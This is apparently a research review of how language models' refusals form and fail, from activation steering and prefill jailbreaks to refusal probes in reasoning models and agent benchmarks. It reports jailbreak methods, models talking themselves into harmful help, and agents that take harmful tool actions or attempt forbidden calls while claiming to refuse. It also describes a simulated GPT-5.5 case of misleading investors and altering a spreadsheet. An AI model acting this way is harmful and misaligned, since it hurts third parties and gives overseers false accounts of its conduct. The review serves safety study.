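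Copying activations from before the harmful word had no effect, because the two requests are identical up to that point. At the harmful word itself, copying caused refusals even in the early layers. The effect was strongest at the tokens just after that word, in the middle layers, where the network seems to combine the word with its context. It then weakened over the rest of the request and partly returned at the last token before the answer. At some positions, copying produced only the start of a refusal. The model wrote "I'm", as if to apologize, but then said it was happy to help.

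A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt would therefore miss the signal at its strongest. The study took measurements only within the request, not within the answer.

A request can also lose its refusal on the way to the answer. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied harmful requests that a model refused when users asked plainly but sometimes answered inside a fictional frame. They paired each one with a harmless request of the same form and measured the difference between the average activations for the two kinds. With r for that difference without the frame and δ for the difference with it, their score is

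$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. A score near 1 means that the difference is as strong with the frame as without it, and a score near 0 means that it has nearly vanished in that direction. When the frame reversed a refusal, the difference stayed strong at the tokens of the request but shrank at the tokens that open the answer. Adding the missing part back at those tokens restored refusals, so the loss helps cause the compliance. Researchers have reported similar drops in the refusal signal at the end of a model's reasoning and when an agent chooses a tool.

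Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the measurements to the answer, working mainly with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared harmful answers with harmless ones to get a harmfulness direction, and refusals with harmful answers to get a refusal direction, averaging over the first 32 tokens in both cases. They then examined answers to three kinds of disguised harmful request. One disguise weakened the harm signal in the prompt, another weakened the refusal signal, and the third weakened both.

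Signs of harm reappeared in all three cases while the model was writing the harmful answer, strongly in two and moderately in the third. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* also detected harm deep into answers that the model went on writing. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm in its answer, but that this does not trigger a refusal.

In the two cases where Chua and colleagues measured a strong harm signal, the refusal signal also rose strongly, yet the model kept complying. They attribute this to the signal coming too late to redirect the answer. Another possible explanation is that the direction they measured isn't enough to cause a refusal once an answer is under way. Because the comparison used the token where each kind of answer had its peak signal, it can't show that recognition lasts throughout the answer.

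Chua and colleagues then trained the models to activate the two signals together. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama and 4.75 for Qwen. The result fits their account, but the training also included written refusals to harmful requests, which could explain part of the improvement.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction to one layer of a multilingual model during a single step. This made refusal more likely when read at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. Adding the direction at every generated token brought refusal back, with a recovery score of 0.65. Refusal in this model therefore seems to need support over many steps of writing. If so, it could fail at many points.

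### Adding the refusing state back

Kwon's study tested which stretch of an answer matters most. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model that refused all 100 harmful requests in a plain test but only 3 percent of them after a short, agreeable prefill. Kwon first recorded the model's average activation over the early part of its answers to 260 harmful requests, without the prefill, when it was refusing. He did the same with the prefill in place, when it was complying, and subtracted:

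$$d = \bar{s}_{\text{refusing}} - \bar{s}_{\text{complying}}$$

He then took 100 different requests, kept the prefill in place, and added d to the activations over various stretches of the answer. As a control, he added a random vector of the same length. He repeated the experiment on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

| Change to the activations | Refusals, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals, Phi-3-mini |
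|---|---|---|
| Refusing state added at the first token only | 13% | 4% |
| Refusing state added over the first half | 74% | 69% |
| Refusing state added over the whole answer | 78% | 71% |
| Random vector added | 0% | 2% |

Adding the refusing state over the first half worked almost as well as adding it throughout. Adding it only at the first token was not enough, so the early stretch that matters is longer than a one-token view of shallow alignment suggests. The change was also fairly selective, raising refusals of harmless requests only from 12 to 18 percent.

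"Half" refers to a short span here. In the study's related position tests, the measured stretch was the prefill plus 18 more tokens, and its first half ended about seven tokens into the new text. The finding therefore applies to roughly the first sentence of an answer and doesn't show whether the same change would work in the fifth paragraph.

In one control, Kwon replaced the whole activation at the start of the answer with an average from harmful requests, and refusal returned every time. It also returned every time when he used an average from harmless requests, so the first result is not strong evidence for a harm signal. Any large enough disruption seems to break the model's continuation, after which it falls back on refusing.

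Adding only the harm direction had a smaller effect. It restored refusal in 42 percent of cases when added over the first half of the answer and 41 percent when added over the whole answer, but in only 6 percent when added over the second half, even at double strength. In a separate run on fresh requests, adding random vectors restored refusal in 13 percent of cases. The refusing state evidently contains more than the recognition of harm.

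An intervention like this shows what can change an outcome, which may differ from what usually changes it. In ordinary use, nothing adds a refusing state from a second run of the model. A natural recovery might begin with a similar internal shift, or it might happen through a different mechanism. To find out, researchers would have to record activations during natural recoveries and compare them with activations from answers in which the model kept complying.

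### How the opening keeps its hold

Kwon's probe results show that the model had registered the request as harmful, but not that it was still detecting harm as it wrote after the prefill. The probe read the last token of the request, which comes before the prefill. Later tokens can't change earlier activations in these models, so the result would have been the same whatever the prefill contained. The evidence for continued detection comes from measurements inside the answer, such as those of Chua and colleagues.

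After a weaker prefill, the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and stronger harm readings did go with refusal. The score was between 0.63 and 0.72, depending on the layer, in a sample of 70 requests. Harm recognition seems to have some influence after a weak prefill but little after a strong one.

To find out how a strong opening keeps the model from refusing, Kwon tested the role of *attention*, the part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. When he blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill, but left the prefill in the text, the refusal rate rose from 3 to 24 percent. It was about 1 percent when he removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, and 4 percent when he blocked attention to the prefill only for later tokens.

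He then repeated the test on the base version of the model. Harmful content fell from 64 to 25 percent when he cut the early link to the prefill, but stayed at 64 percent in the control. A model without safety training has no safety mechanism for the prefill to switch off, so the prefill's effect in this test must come mostly from the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. A base model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results.

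Safety training affects what happens once that hold weakens. The trained model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusing words as the base model did. But 24 percent is far from full recovery, and in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, harmful content fell but refusals did not clearly return. The opening must also influence the answer in ways that this cut doesn't block.

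This is the best evidence so far that the text already written can keep a model complying without any special failure of its safety training. However, it comes from prefilled answers by small models, and Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a separate check, the amount of harmful content moved in the opposite direction to the refusal counts, so the phrase list is unlikely to have produced the main effects.

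### Finishing the sentence first

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines a recovery in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, wrote the whole answer itself. The prompt concealed a dangerous subject in a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, began to give instructions and finished the sentence. It then started a new sentence with "However" and refused to provide details.

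The researchers used *circuit tracing*. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network out of *features*, units that respond to recognisable things such as a topic or the end of a sentence. For a chosen token in the answer, they graphed the features that had made it more or less likely. They could then suppress or strengthen some of those features in the real model to test whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

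According to the graphs, Haiku assembled the concealed word piece by piece without connecting it to the idea of a harmful request. Features for that idea became strongly active only after the model had restated the request in its own answer, when it was already mid-sentence. At one point early in the sentence, it still had about a 5 percent chance of breaking off to refuse. Later in the sentence, it was very likely to continue until the sentence or clause ended.

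Other features favoured text that was grammatical and consistent with what came before. Once the sentence ended, the model could break from the earlier text and remain grammatical. Features for a new sentence and for a harmful request then combined to make "However" likely. Anthropic concludes that the tendency to complete the sentence grammatically had delayed the refusal, even though the model had by then detected that it should refuse.

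The researchers tested this by switching off the new-sentence features. When they held the network's attention patterns fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without "However". When they let attention respond to the change, the model continued to comply. The end of the sentence therefore seems to help a refusal begin, but partly through changes in attention that the graph leaves out. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

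The same pull can keep a refusal going. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a harmless question about detecting a bomb, with the key word spelled out letter by letter. Haiku refused and wrongly said the question was about creating explosives. It had begun a sentence about what it did not provide, and completing that sentence required a harmful activity. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence correctly named bomb detection instead.

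In this case the graph didn't explain why the refusal began. Many of its links led back to error terms, which represent activity the substitute network doesn't reproduce. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The two cases show that a partly written sentence can keep a model refusing or complying, but two hand-picked prompts and one model can't show how often this happens.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) reports a broader test of open models, in which refusals tended to come after a sentence had ended. The paper also found that training models to refuse abruptly, even in mid-sentence, generalised poorly to new cases and increased harmful answers from one model, Qwen3-4B.

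## Changes between a model's reasoning and its answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its answer without writing out any reasoning first, so it could switch between refusing and complying only within the answer, where the user would see it. A reasoning model can also switch during its written reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, or at the *handover*, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning and the answer begins. When a model switches at the handover, its reasoning leads toward refusing but its answer complies, or the reverse.

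Researchers have looked for where these changes happen by rerunning the reasoning from different points, measuring the model's internal activity along the way, and reading the text for signs of a decision. Their results seem to conflict. Reruns suggest that the first sentence of the reasoning can determine the outcome, while internal measurements suggest that in some models a tendency to refuse lasts until the final few tokens of the reasoning and then disappears.

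### Rerunning the reasoning from each sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues first checked whether the reasoning affects the outcome. They gave four open models 2,446 requests, ranging from clearly harmful to borderline. For each request, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and five answers from each piece. A grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, detailed help. If the request alone determined the outcome, answers from the same piece of reasoning would vary about as much as answers from different pieces.

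| Model | Spread over all answers to a request | Spread over answers from the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

*Average standard deviation of the answers' scores.*

The first three models are *distilled*, meaning they learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model. GPT-OSS-20B learned through reward-based training, which included reasoning about safety rules. Once its reasoning is fixed, its answer is nearly certain. In the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about half of the spread remains after the reasoning is fixed, so the same reasoning can still lead to quite different answers. Some of that spread may be differences between vague and detailed help, because the score measures both. The rest must come from the handover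 or the answer itself.

To locate a decision within the reasoning, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the text after each sentence. The model then wrote the rest of the reasoning and a new answer ten times from each cut. The invented example below applies this method to reasoning that originally ended in harmful help.

| Reasoning kept | Refusals in 10 continuations |
|---|---|
| None, only the request | 5 |
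| Up to sentence 1, which restates the request | 6 |
| Up to sentence 2, which wonders who is asking | 5 |
| Up to sentence 3, which settles on a harmless purpose | 1 |
| Up to sentence 4, which plans the answer | 0 |
| Up to sentence 5, which adds a warning | 0 |

The refusal rate falls from 50 to 10 percent at sentence 3, so the decision lies there. The smaller changes before it are probably noise, since a true rate of 50 percent gives exactly five refusals in ten only about a quarter of the time. It gives one refusal or none only about 1 percent of the time. Instead of the refusal rate, the researchers tracked the spread of the scores, which is widest when the model refuses half the time and shrinks to zero as the outcome becomes certain.

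They applied this method to two of the four models, with 32 requests for each. In the distilled Llama model, the spread fell sharply within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually throughout the reasoning.

In a further test, the distilled Llama model was given only an opening sentence and continued from it 15 times. For one request, the average score was 0.00 when the opening described someone else asking for the information, and 0.98 when an opening with almost the same content treated the question as the model's own to work out. The same two sentences produced a similar gap in the distilled Qwen model, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00, possibly because both models had imitated DeepSeek-R1. The first sentence did not always determine the outcome, though. For another request, two openings of the second kind gave average scores of 0.32 and 0.48.

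The choice of requests limits what these results can show. Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only requests whose scores varied widely from one piece of reasoning to the next (a standard deviation of at least 0.43) but hardly at all among answers that followed the same reasoning (0.03 or less). If every answer scored either 0 or 1, the first condition would mean that the model refused between about a quarter and three quarters of the time. Together, the two conditions would exclude most changes at the handover. If the model always dropped its refusal there, every answer would be harmful and the scores would not vary. If it dropped the refusal only sometimes after the same reasoning, the scores for that reasoning would vary too much. The experiment therefore shows where the model decides in cases where the reasoning determines the answer, but not how common those cases are.

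*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* used a much broader set of requests, 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless. It cut the reasoning of four open models at various points and sampled eight answers from each cut. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the variation among answers was already below 0.2, on a scale where choosing between refusal and compliance by coin flip would average 0.875. This held for GPT-OSS-20B too, so the gradual shifts the other study found in that model may be typical only of requests it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

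The paper also compared each model's usual answer with reasoning switched on and off, using 32 runs per request in each setting. Depending on the model, 70 to 97 percent of requests had the same outcome in both settings. When reasoning changed the outcome, it made three of the models more likely to comply and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

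### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, followed refusal through the reasoning with a probe. From the activation h_j at token j, the probe computes a *refusal score*, its estimate of the probability that the model will refuse:

$$s_j = \sigma(w^\top h_j + b)$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples of harmful requests that the model had refused and ordinary requests that it had answered, using the activation at the end of the marker that closes the reasoning. The probe was over 95 percent accurate on validation examples. They then applied it to every token from the request to the end of the reasoning.

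In models with weak safety training, the score rose gradually, levelled off, and dropped abruptly in the last few tokens, at the closing marker. Yin and colleagues call this drop the *refusal cliff*. It appeared in the distilled Llama and Qwen models that Yamaguchi and colleagues also studied, and was larger in the later layers of the network. Before the drop, the scores were about as high as in safer models of the same families. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and the Qwen3 thinking models, which were safer, showed little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

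The closing marker is nearly the same in every answer, so something earlier in the text must cause the difference. Each layer has many *attention heads*, which carry information forward from earlier text in parallel. Yin and colleagues fed each head's contribution at the cliff to the probe separately. A few heads, mostly in the later layers, lowered the probe's score. The two distilled models gave harmful answers to about 32 percent of requests in the JailbreakBench test set. Switching off the heads selected by a 3 percent threshold reduced that share to below 10 percent.

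That result supports the idea that these heads suppress refusal, but in Kwon's small Qwen model any large enough disruption restored refusal. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would help rule out a general disruption effect here. Yin and colleagues warn that such changes can damage other abilities and that networks can compensate for missing parts.

A more serious doubt is whether the high scores before the drop reflect a tendency to refuse. The probe's training data contained no harmful requests that the model had answered, so the probe could reach high accuracy just by detecting a harmful subject. It also learned only from the end of the reasoning, so its readings there are more trustworthy than those in the middle.

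Readings from single tokens are also noisy. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested probes for harmfulness on seven reasoning models, including two from the Gemma 4 family. On a scale from 0 to 1, single-token readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Probes that combined many tokens predicted harmful answers better in all 28 comparisons. Averaging over many requests would largely cancel out random swings, so they probably don't explain a drop that always comes at the same place, but they make it risky to diagnose a cliff in a single answer.

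In a test that depends less on the probe, Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. The drop was smaller, and the model refused more often. The later reasoning must therefore contribute to the harmful answer, even if the loss of refusal becomes visible only at the end.

### Separating the text from the internal state

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested the step from reasoning to answer by changing the written reasoning and the model's activations separately. They used the distilled Llama model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. In some conditions, they used a refusal direction to shift its activations away from refusal.

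| Activations | Reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Shifted | Original | 39% |
| Shifted | Removed | 70% |
| Shifted | Rewritten during the shift | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten during the shift | 48% |

The model made the shift less often with its original reasoning than with no reasoning. Written reasons for refusing evidently help it keep refusing.

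In the last row, the model received reasoning that had nearly always led to help, but its activations were back to normal. It refused about half the time. These refusals are recoveries at the handover, but artificial ones, because the model would not normally have written that reasoning. They show that the text of the reasoning can strongly influence the answer without fully determining it. All the results come from one distilled model, one of the two whose answers varied most when the reasoning stayed the same.

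### Noting a danger and then helping

When a model helps with a dangerous request, its reasoning often mentions the danger before overriding that judgment. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *self-jailbreak* in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They tested models on 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes many disguised attempts to get harmful help. A guard model judged the answers, and a separate language model checked whether the reasoning had explicitly identified the risk. Self-jailbreak accounted for 93.7 percent of DeepSeek-R1's harmful answers and was the main cause of harmful answers in every model they tested.

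The researchers read examples by hand, found three recurring patterns, and then labelled the cases from five models.

| Category | What happens in the reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The model decides that a warning will make the answer safe enough | 57.0% | 57.0–59.0% |
| Benign reframing | The model decides that the user has a harmless purpose, such as study | 40.9% | 36.9–40.9% |
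| Logical fallacies | The model gets entangled in contradictory conditions in the request and draws a wrong conclusion | 2.1% | 2.1–5.2% |

*Share of self-jailbreak cases in each category.*

The largest category may contain few reversals in the strict sense. A model that identifies a danger and decides to add a warning may never have been likely to refuse. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) labels a sentence as safety-aware only if it recognises the harm and uses that as a reason to withhold help. A sentence that only calls a request illegal or risky does not count if the model could still go on to help. Under this stricter rule, many of the warnings would probably not count as a refusal that the model later abandoned.

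A small medical test suggests that a model can recognize that a request is unsafe without forming a refusal. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated a model's internal activity into text while it handled unsafe clinical requests. The model refused 14 requests and complied with 6. The translated text showed safety concerns in both groups, but it showed a refusal only in the 14 refused cases, mostly after the model had begun to write. The model therefore did not drop an earlier refusal when it complied with the other six.

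The 93.7 percent figure also needs a comparison. If DeepSeek-R1 mentions a risk in nearly all its reasoning about harmful requests, nearly all its harmful answers will follow such a mention, whatever caused them. A better measure would compare how often the model helps after mentioning a risk with how often it helps without mentioning one.

Benign reframing is closer to a real change of course. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels individual sentences of reasoning, distinguishes asking what the user intends from deciding that the intent is harmless and using that as a reason to proceed. It calls the second step *intent rationalization*. In the invented example above, the model asks about intent in sentence 2 and decides it is harmless in sentence 3. But the outcome may already be fixed before a sentence that sounds decisive, and a reader can't tell without rerunning the reasoning.

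*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* examined switches between refusal and compliance in models' reasoning about 500 requests. Three language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of runs, depending on the model, contained at least one switch. The researchers then cut the reasoning off before and after each switch and sampled 100 answers from each point. Between 71 and 92 percent of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. About three quarters came when at least 95 percent of the answers already fell on one side. Of the switches that did have a significant effect, 87 to 98 percent moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

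Self-persuasion may therefore cause some harmful answers, but it does so less often than a reader would conclude from the text. The four models in this test are much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so we can't infer from the figures how many of its self-jailbreaks are only apparent.

### Early decisions and late losses

The two studies used different requests, which may explain why one found that the outcome depends on the first sentence and the other found that refusal lasts until the closing marker. Yamaguchi and colleagues' selection left out most of the cases in which a cliff could occur. A difference between models can't explain the apparent conflict, because both studies included the same distilled Llama model.

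The two methods also measure different things. Rerunning shows how predictable the final answer is, while the refusal score describes the network's state at one moment. Suppose the score stays at 0.9 throughout the reasoning and always drops to 0.1 at the closing marker. The model would then comply whichever sentence it was rerun from, so rerunning would correctly show that the outcome was predictable from the start. The probe would also be correct in showing a sharp drop at the marker.

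The effect of cutting the reasoning short fits this explanation. An opening sentence can lead to reasoning that usually ends in a decision to help, but the model may still refuse if it has to answer before reaching that decision.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* also found that the difference in internal activity between refusing and complying runs was already clear at the first token of the reasoning, shrank in the middle and grew again near the end. If complying runs look much like refusing ones in the middle, a probe could give them high refusal scores until near the end. This only partly confirms the cliff, because the models tested included Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-8B, which belong to families in which Yin and colleagues found little or no drop.

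In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a newer result that is harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families, averaging a refusal signal over all layers and tracking it through the text. The signal looked fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request. At the first token of the reasoning, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped in the distilled ones. The gap widened greatly in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models but only a little in the 7-billion-parameter model.

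When the researchers replaced that first token with a single safety-related token, the attack success rate fell from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in the 7-billion-parameter one. These are the two distilled models in which Yin and colleagues found a drop at the end.

The refusal signal could drop both at the start and at the end. Yin and colleagues could easily have missed a one-token dip because they stretched reasoning of different lengths to a common scale, and their scores did rise before levelling off. But *First Token Matters* also found that preventing the first drop left a stronger refusal signal throughout the reasoning. This implies that the signal is normally weak in the middle, where Yin and colleagues' scores were high.

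The most likely explanation is that Yin and colleagues' probe partly detects harm. The probe's score could then stay high throughout the reasoning because the model still represents the request as harmful, even though the model's tendency to refuse has been weak since the first token. The score would drop at the closing marker, where the probe learned to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers. Testing this would require taking both measures on the same runs, with a probe trained on harmful requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

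### What the written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can look safe and still lead to a harmful answer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found this in 3 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of requests. Their probes detected only about 40 percent of these cases at a setting that raised false alarms on 5 percent of safe answers.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) grades the reasoning and the answer separately for 15 models, including Gemini Pro 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It calls unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer a *leak*, and safe-looking reasoning followed by an unsafe answer an *escape*. A leak is often a recovery, but anyone who can see the reasoning still gets the harmful content. An escape is a refuse-then-comply reversal only if the model decided to refuse in its reasoning, and safe-looking reasoning may contain no such decision.

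In all 15 models, the reasoning was on average more harmful than the answers, based on about 41,000 requests per model. The differences were tiny, at most 0.028 on a scale from 1 to 5, because most of the text was harmless. Serious failures were concentrated in a few small models.

Yang, Meier and colleagues point out that companies don't release the reasoning of commercial models in unaltered form. If the released reasoning has no sentence about danger, the model may never have written one, or the company's processing may have removed it.

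Even a model's complete reasoning may not mention harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which had access to unsummarised reasoning, found that agents explicitly considered harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the text alone can't show whether the agent failed to recognise the harm or recognised it without writing it down.

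## Agents that refuse late, or refuse in words while acting

An agent's trajectory includes its tool calls, so researchers can see what it did even when its reasoning never mentions harm. The order of events also matters more than in a chatbot's answer, because a tool call takes effect when it runs. For example, if an agent transfers money and then refuses to continue, the refusal doesn't reverse the transfer.

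Runs labeled "refused" can therefore have very different consequences. Suppose a user asks an agent to trick someone into giving away private information. The task has five steps: look up the person's public profile, save notes, open an account in a false name, send a deceptive message, and collect the reply. The first two steps are harmless in themselves, but the other three are not.

| Order of events | What the agent does | Harmful steps taken |
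|---|---|---|
| Harmless preparation, then refusal | Looks up the profile, saves notes, declines to open the false account | 0 of 3 |
| Harmful steps, then refusal | Also opens the account and sends the message, then declines to collect the reply | 2 of 3 |
| Refusal, then harmful steps | Declines the task, then carries out all of it | 3 of 3 |

An agent that stops at the false account has refused late, but it may not have changed course, since it may judge each step only when it reaches it. An agent that sends the message and then declines has recovered, but too late to protect the target. An agent that declines and then carries out every step has refused and then complied, and a grader that only looks for a refusal would record that run as safe.

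### Stopping after the work has begun

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks, with software that simulated 53 general tools such as web search and email. Experts checked a planned solution for each task and labelled every step as harmful or harmless. With h_k = 1 if step k is harmful and e_k = 1 if the agent carried it out, the *harm progression score* of a run is

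$$\text{HPS} = \frac{\sum_{k} e_k\, h_k}{\sum_{k} h_k}$$

The three invented runs above would score 0, 0.67 and 1. The table gives results for six of the eight models.

| Model | Refused before any step | Refused after starting | Average harm progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 57.1% | 0.137 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 38.7% | 40.0% | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 72.3% | 2.1% | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.9% | 5.6% | 0.300 |
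| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 1.6% | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 26.1% | 1.1% | 0.689 |

About three quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started work, as did half of GPT-5-Mini's. For the other six models, the share was at most 9.9 percent. Ma and colleagues attribute the GPT-5 models' low harm scores to their stopping partway.

That is only part of the explanation. GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct each refused about three quarters of the tasks, but Qwen nearly always did so before taking any step. A refusal at the outset has a harm score of zero, so a late refusal can't improve on it. If the averages cover all harmful tasks, as they appear to, GPT-5's lower average harm score must come from the tasks it never refused, where it completed fewer of the harmful steps. It may have skipped some steps or failed at them. Late refusals still helped GPT-5 limit harm, since it refused so few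 tasks at the outset.

The averages also limit how much harm GPT-5 can have done before refusing. Even if all its harmful steps had come in runs it later refused, it would have completed about 24 percent of the harmful steps in those runs (0.137 divided by 0.571). Many of its late refusals therefore probably followed only harmless preparation.

In one published run, a user asked an agent to research a company and a person, create a deceptive identity, email a suspicious link and schedule a meeting. The agent collected public background information and stored notes, then refused to create the identity or send the email. It offered templates for contacting people openly and with their consent instead. In another run, an agent installed monitoring software, analysed an employee's posts for signs of burnout and emailed outside recruiters, all without refusing. The experts had labelled the installation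 as harmful, so some harm would already have been done even if the agent had refused at the second step.

The labels may understate the harm in the preparation. A search for public information is labelled harmless even when it serves a harmful plan, but a user who wants to deceive someone can use the notes the agent leaves behind. A score of zero therefore means only that none of the agent's steps was harmful in itself, and the user may still be better prepared to carry out the plan.

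When Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether the harmful tasks could cause harm, they answered yes more than 99 percent of the time. GPT-5 could therefore recognise the danger in advance, at least when asked. When the researchers supplied the right tool at each step, so that the agent didn't have to plan, refusals rose from 78 to 91 percent for GPT-5 and from 27 to 70 percent for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The researchers conclude that planning competes with safety, though a ready-made sequence of tools may also make a harmful purpose more obvious.

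Late refusals were much rarer in experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues, who also tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 44 harmful tasks from the agent benchmark AgentHarm, each with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. Only a small percentage of refusals were delayed, meaning that the agent had already made at least one tool call before refusing.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An agent can refuse a plainly harmful request at once if it receives the full instructions at the start, but many of Ma and colleagues' tasks conceal the user's purpose or begin with harmless steps. The rate of late refusals therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model.

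Hadeliya and colleagues mainly studied how refusals change when an agent has a lot of text to read. They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler before or after the task, consisting of random tokens, fiction, reference articles or descriptions of other tasks. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to nearly 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80 percent and fell to roughly 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but to half its original level according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals as the text grew longer, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that long inputs weaken a model's ability to spot harm at the start, so it notices later.

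The agents also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on them fell from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task may stop with words that sound like a refusal, and this could happen as easily after several tool calls as at the start.

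*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent that refused only after it had taken harmful steps. In a simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. It told the investors that they would share $180,000, although a lawyer had written that nobody should send the notice until she had approved the figure. When an investor questioned the amount, it drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, then removed that payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes to imply approval of the payment.

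That refusal protected the minutes, but the investors already had the misleading notice. Each step also followed a new message from the founder, and the last request was the most blatant. GPT-5.5 may have had the same limit throughout and reached it only with the minutes. The case is therefore clear evidence of a refusal that came too late, but weaker evidence that the model's limit changed.

### Refusing in the text, acting through the tool

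In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for runs in which an agent refuses in writing but also attempts the forbidden action. In February 2026 they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in six simulated workplaces, including a pharmaceutical company and a law office. Each workplace had four or five tools, seven requests an agent should refuse and two it could safely carry out. Most of the harmful requests used a known manipulation technique.

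The researchers ran every request with three system prompts. A neutral one told the agent to use its tools to help. A safety-focused one added that the agent should check that an action was authorised and explain any refusal. A third encouraged it to call tools early and often. The researchers also varied the wording of the requests and whether software monitored or blocked the tool calls. With three repetitions of each combination, they had 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them with a harmful request.

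Fixed rules scored each run x. Let F(x) be the set of forbidden calls the agent attempted. Let refusal(x) be true if its final message matched a list of refusal phrases, and pii(x) be true if the text revealed personal data that the researchers had planted. Then

$$\text{GAP}(x) = \text{refusal}(x)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{pii}(x)\;\wedge\;\big(F(x)\neq\varnothing\big)$$

The agent's final message declined and kept the data private, but the agent had attempted at least one forbidden call. The table shows how often this happened and how often the agents attempted no forbidden calls.

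| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | No forbidden call: safety-minded | No forbidden call: tool-encouraging | GAP: neutral | GAP: safety-minded | GAP: tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
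| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

*Shares of runs with a harmful request, under three system prompts.*

Even with the safety-minded prompt, 219 runs, about 5 percent of the harmful ones, met the definition, and every model had some. The agent had made one forbidden call in 167 of these runs and two in the other 52.

Text refusals were least reliable for GPT-5.2 with the tool-encouraging prompt. It refused in its final message in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79.3 percent) it had also attempted a forbidden call. Under the same prompt, the rate was 7.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3 and 53.2 percent for the other four models. These are percentages of text refusals, which is why GPT-5.2's is so much higher than the 28 percent in the table.

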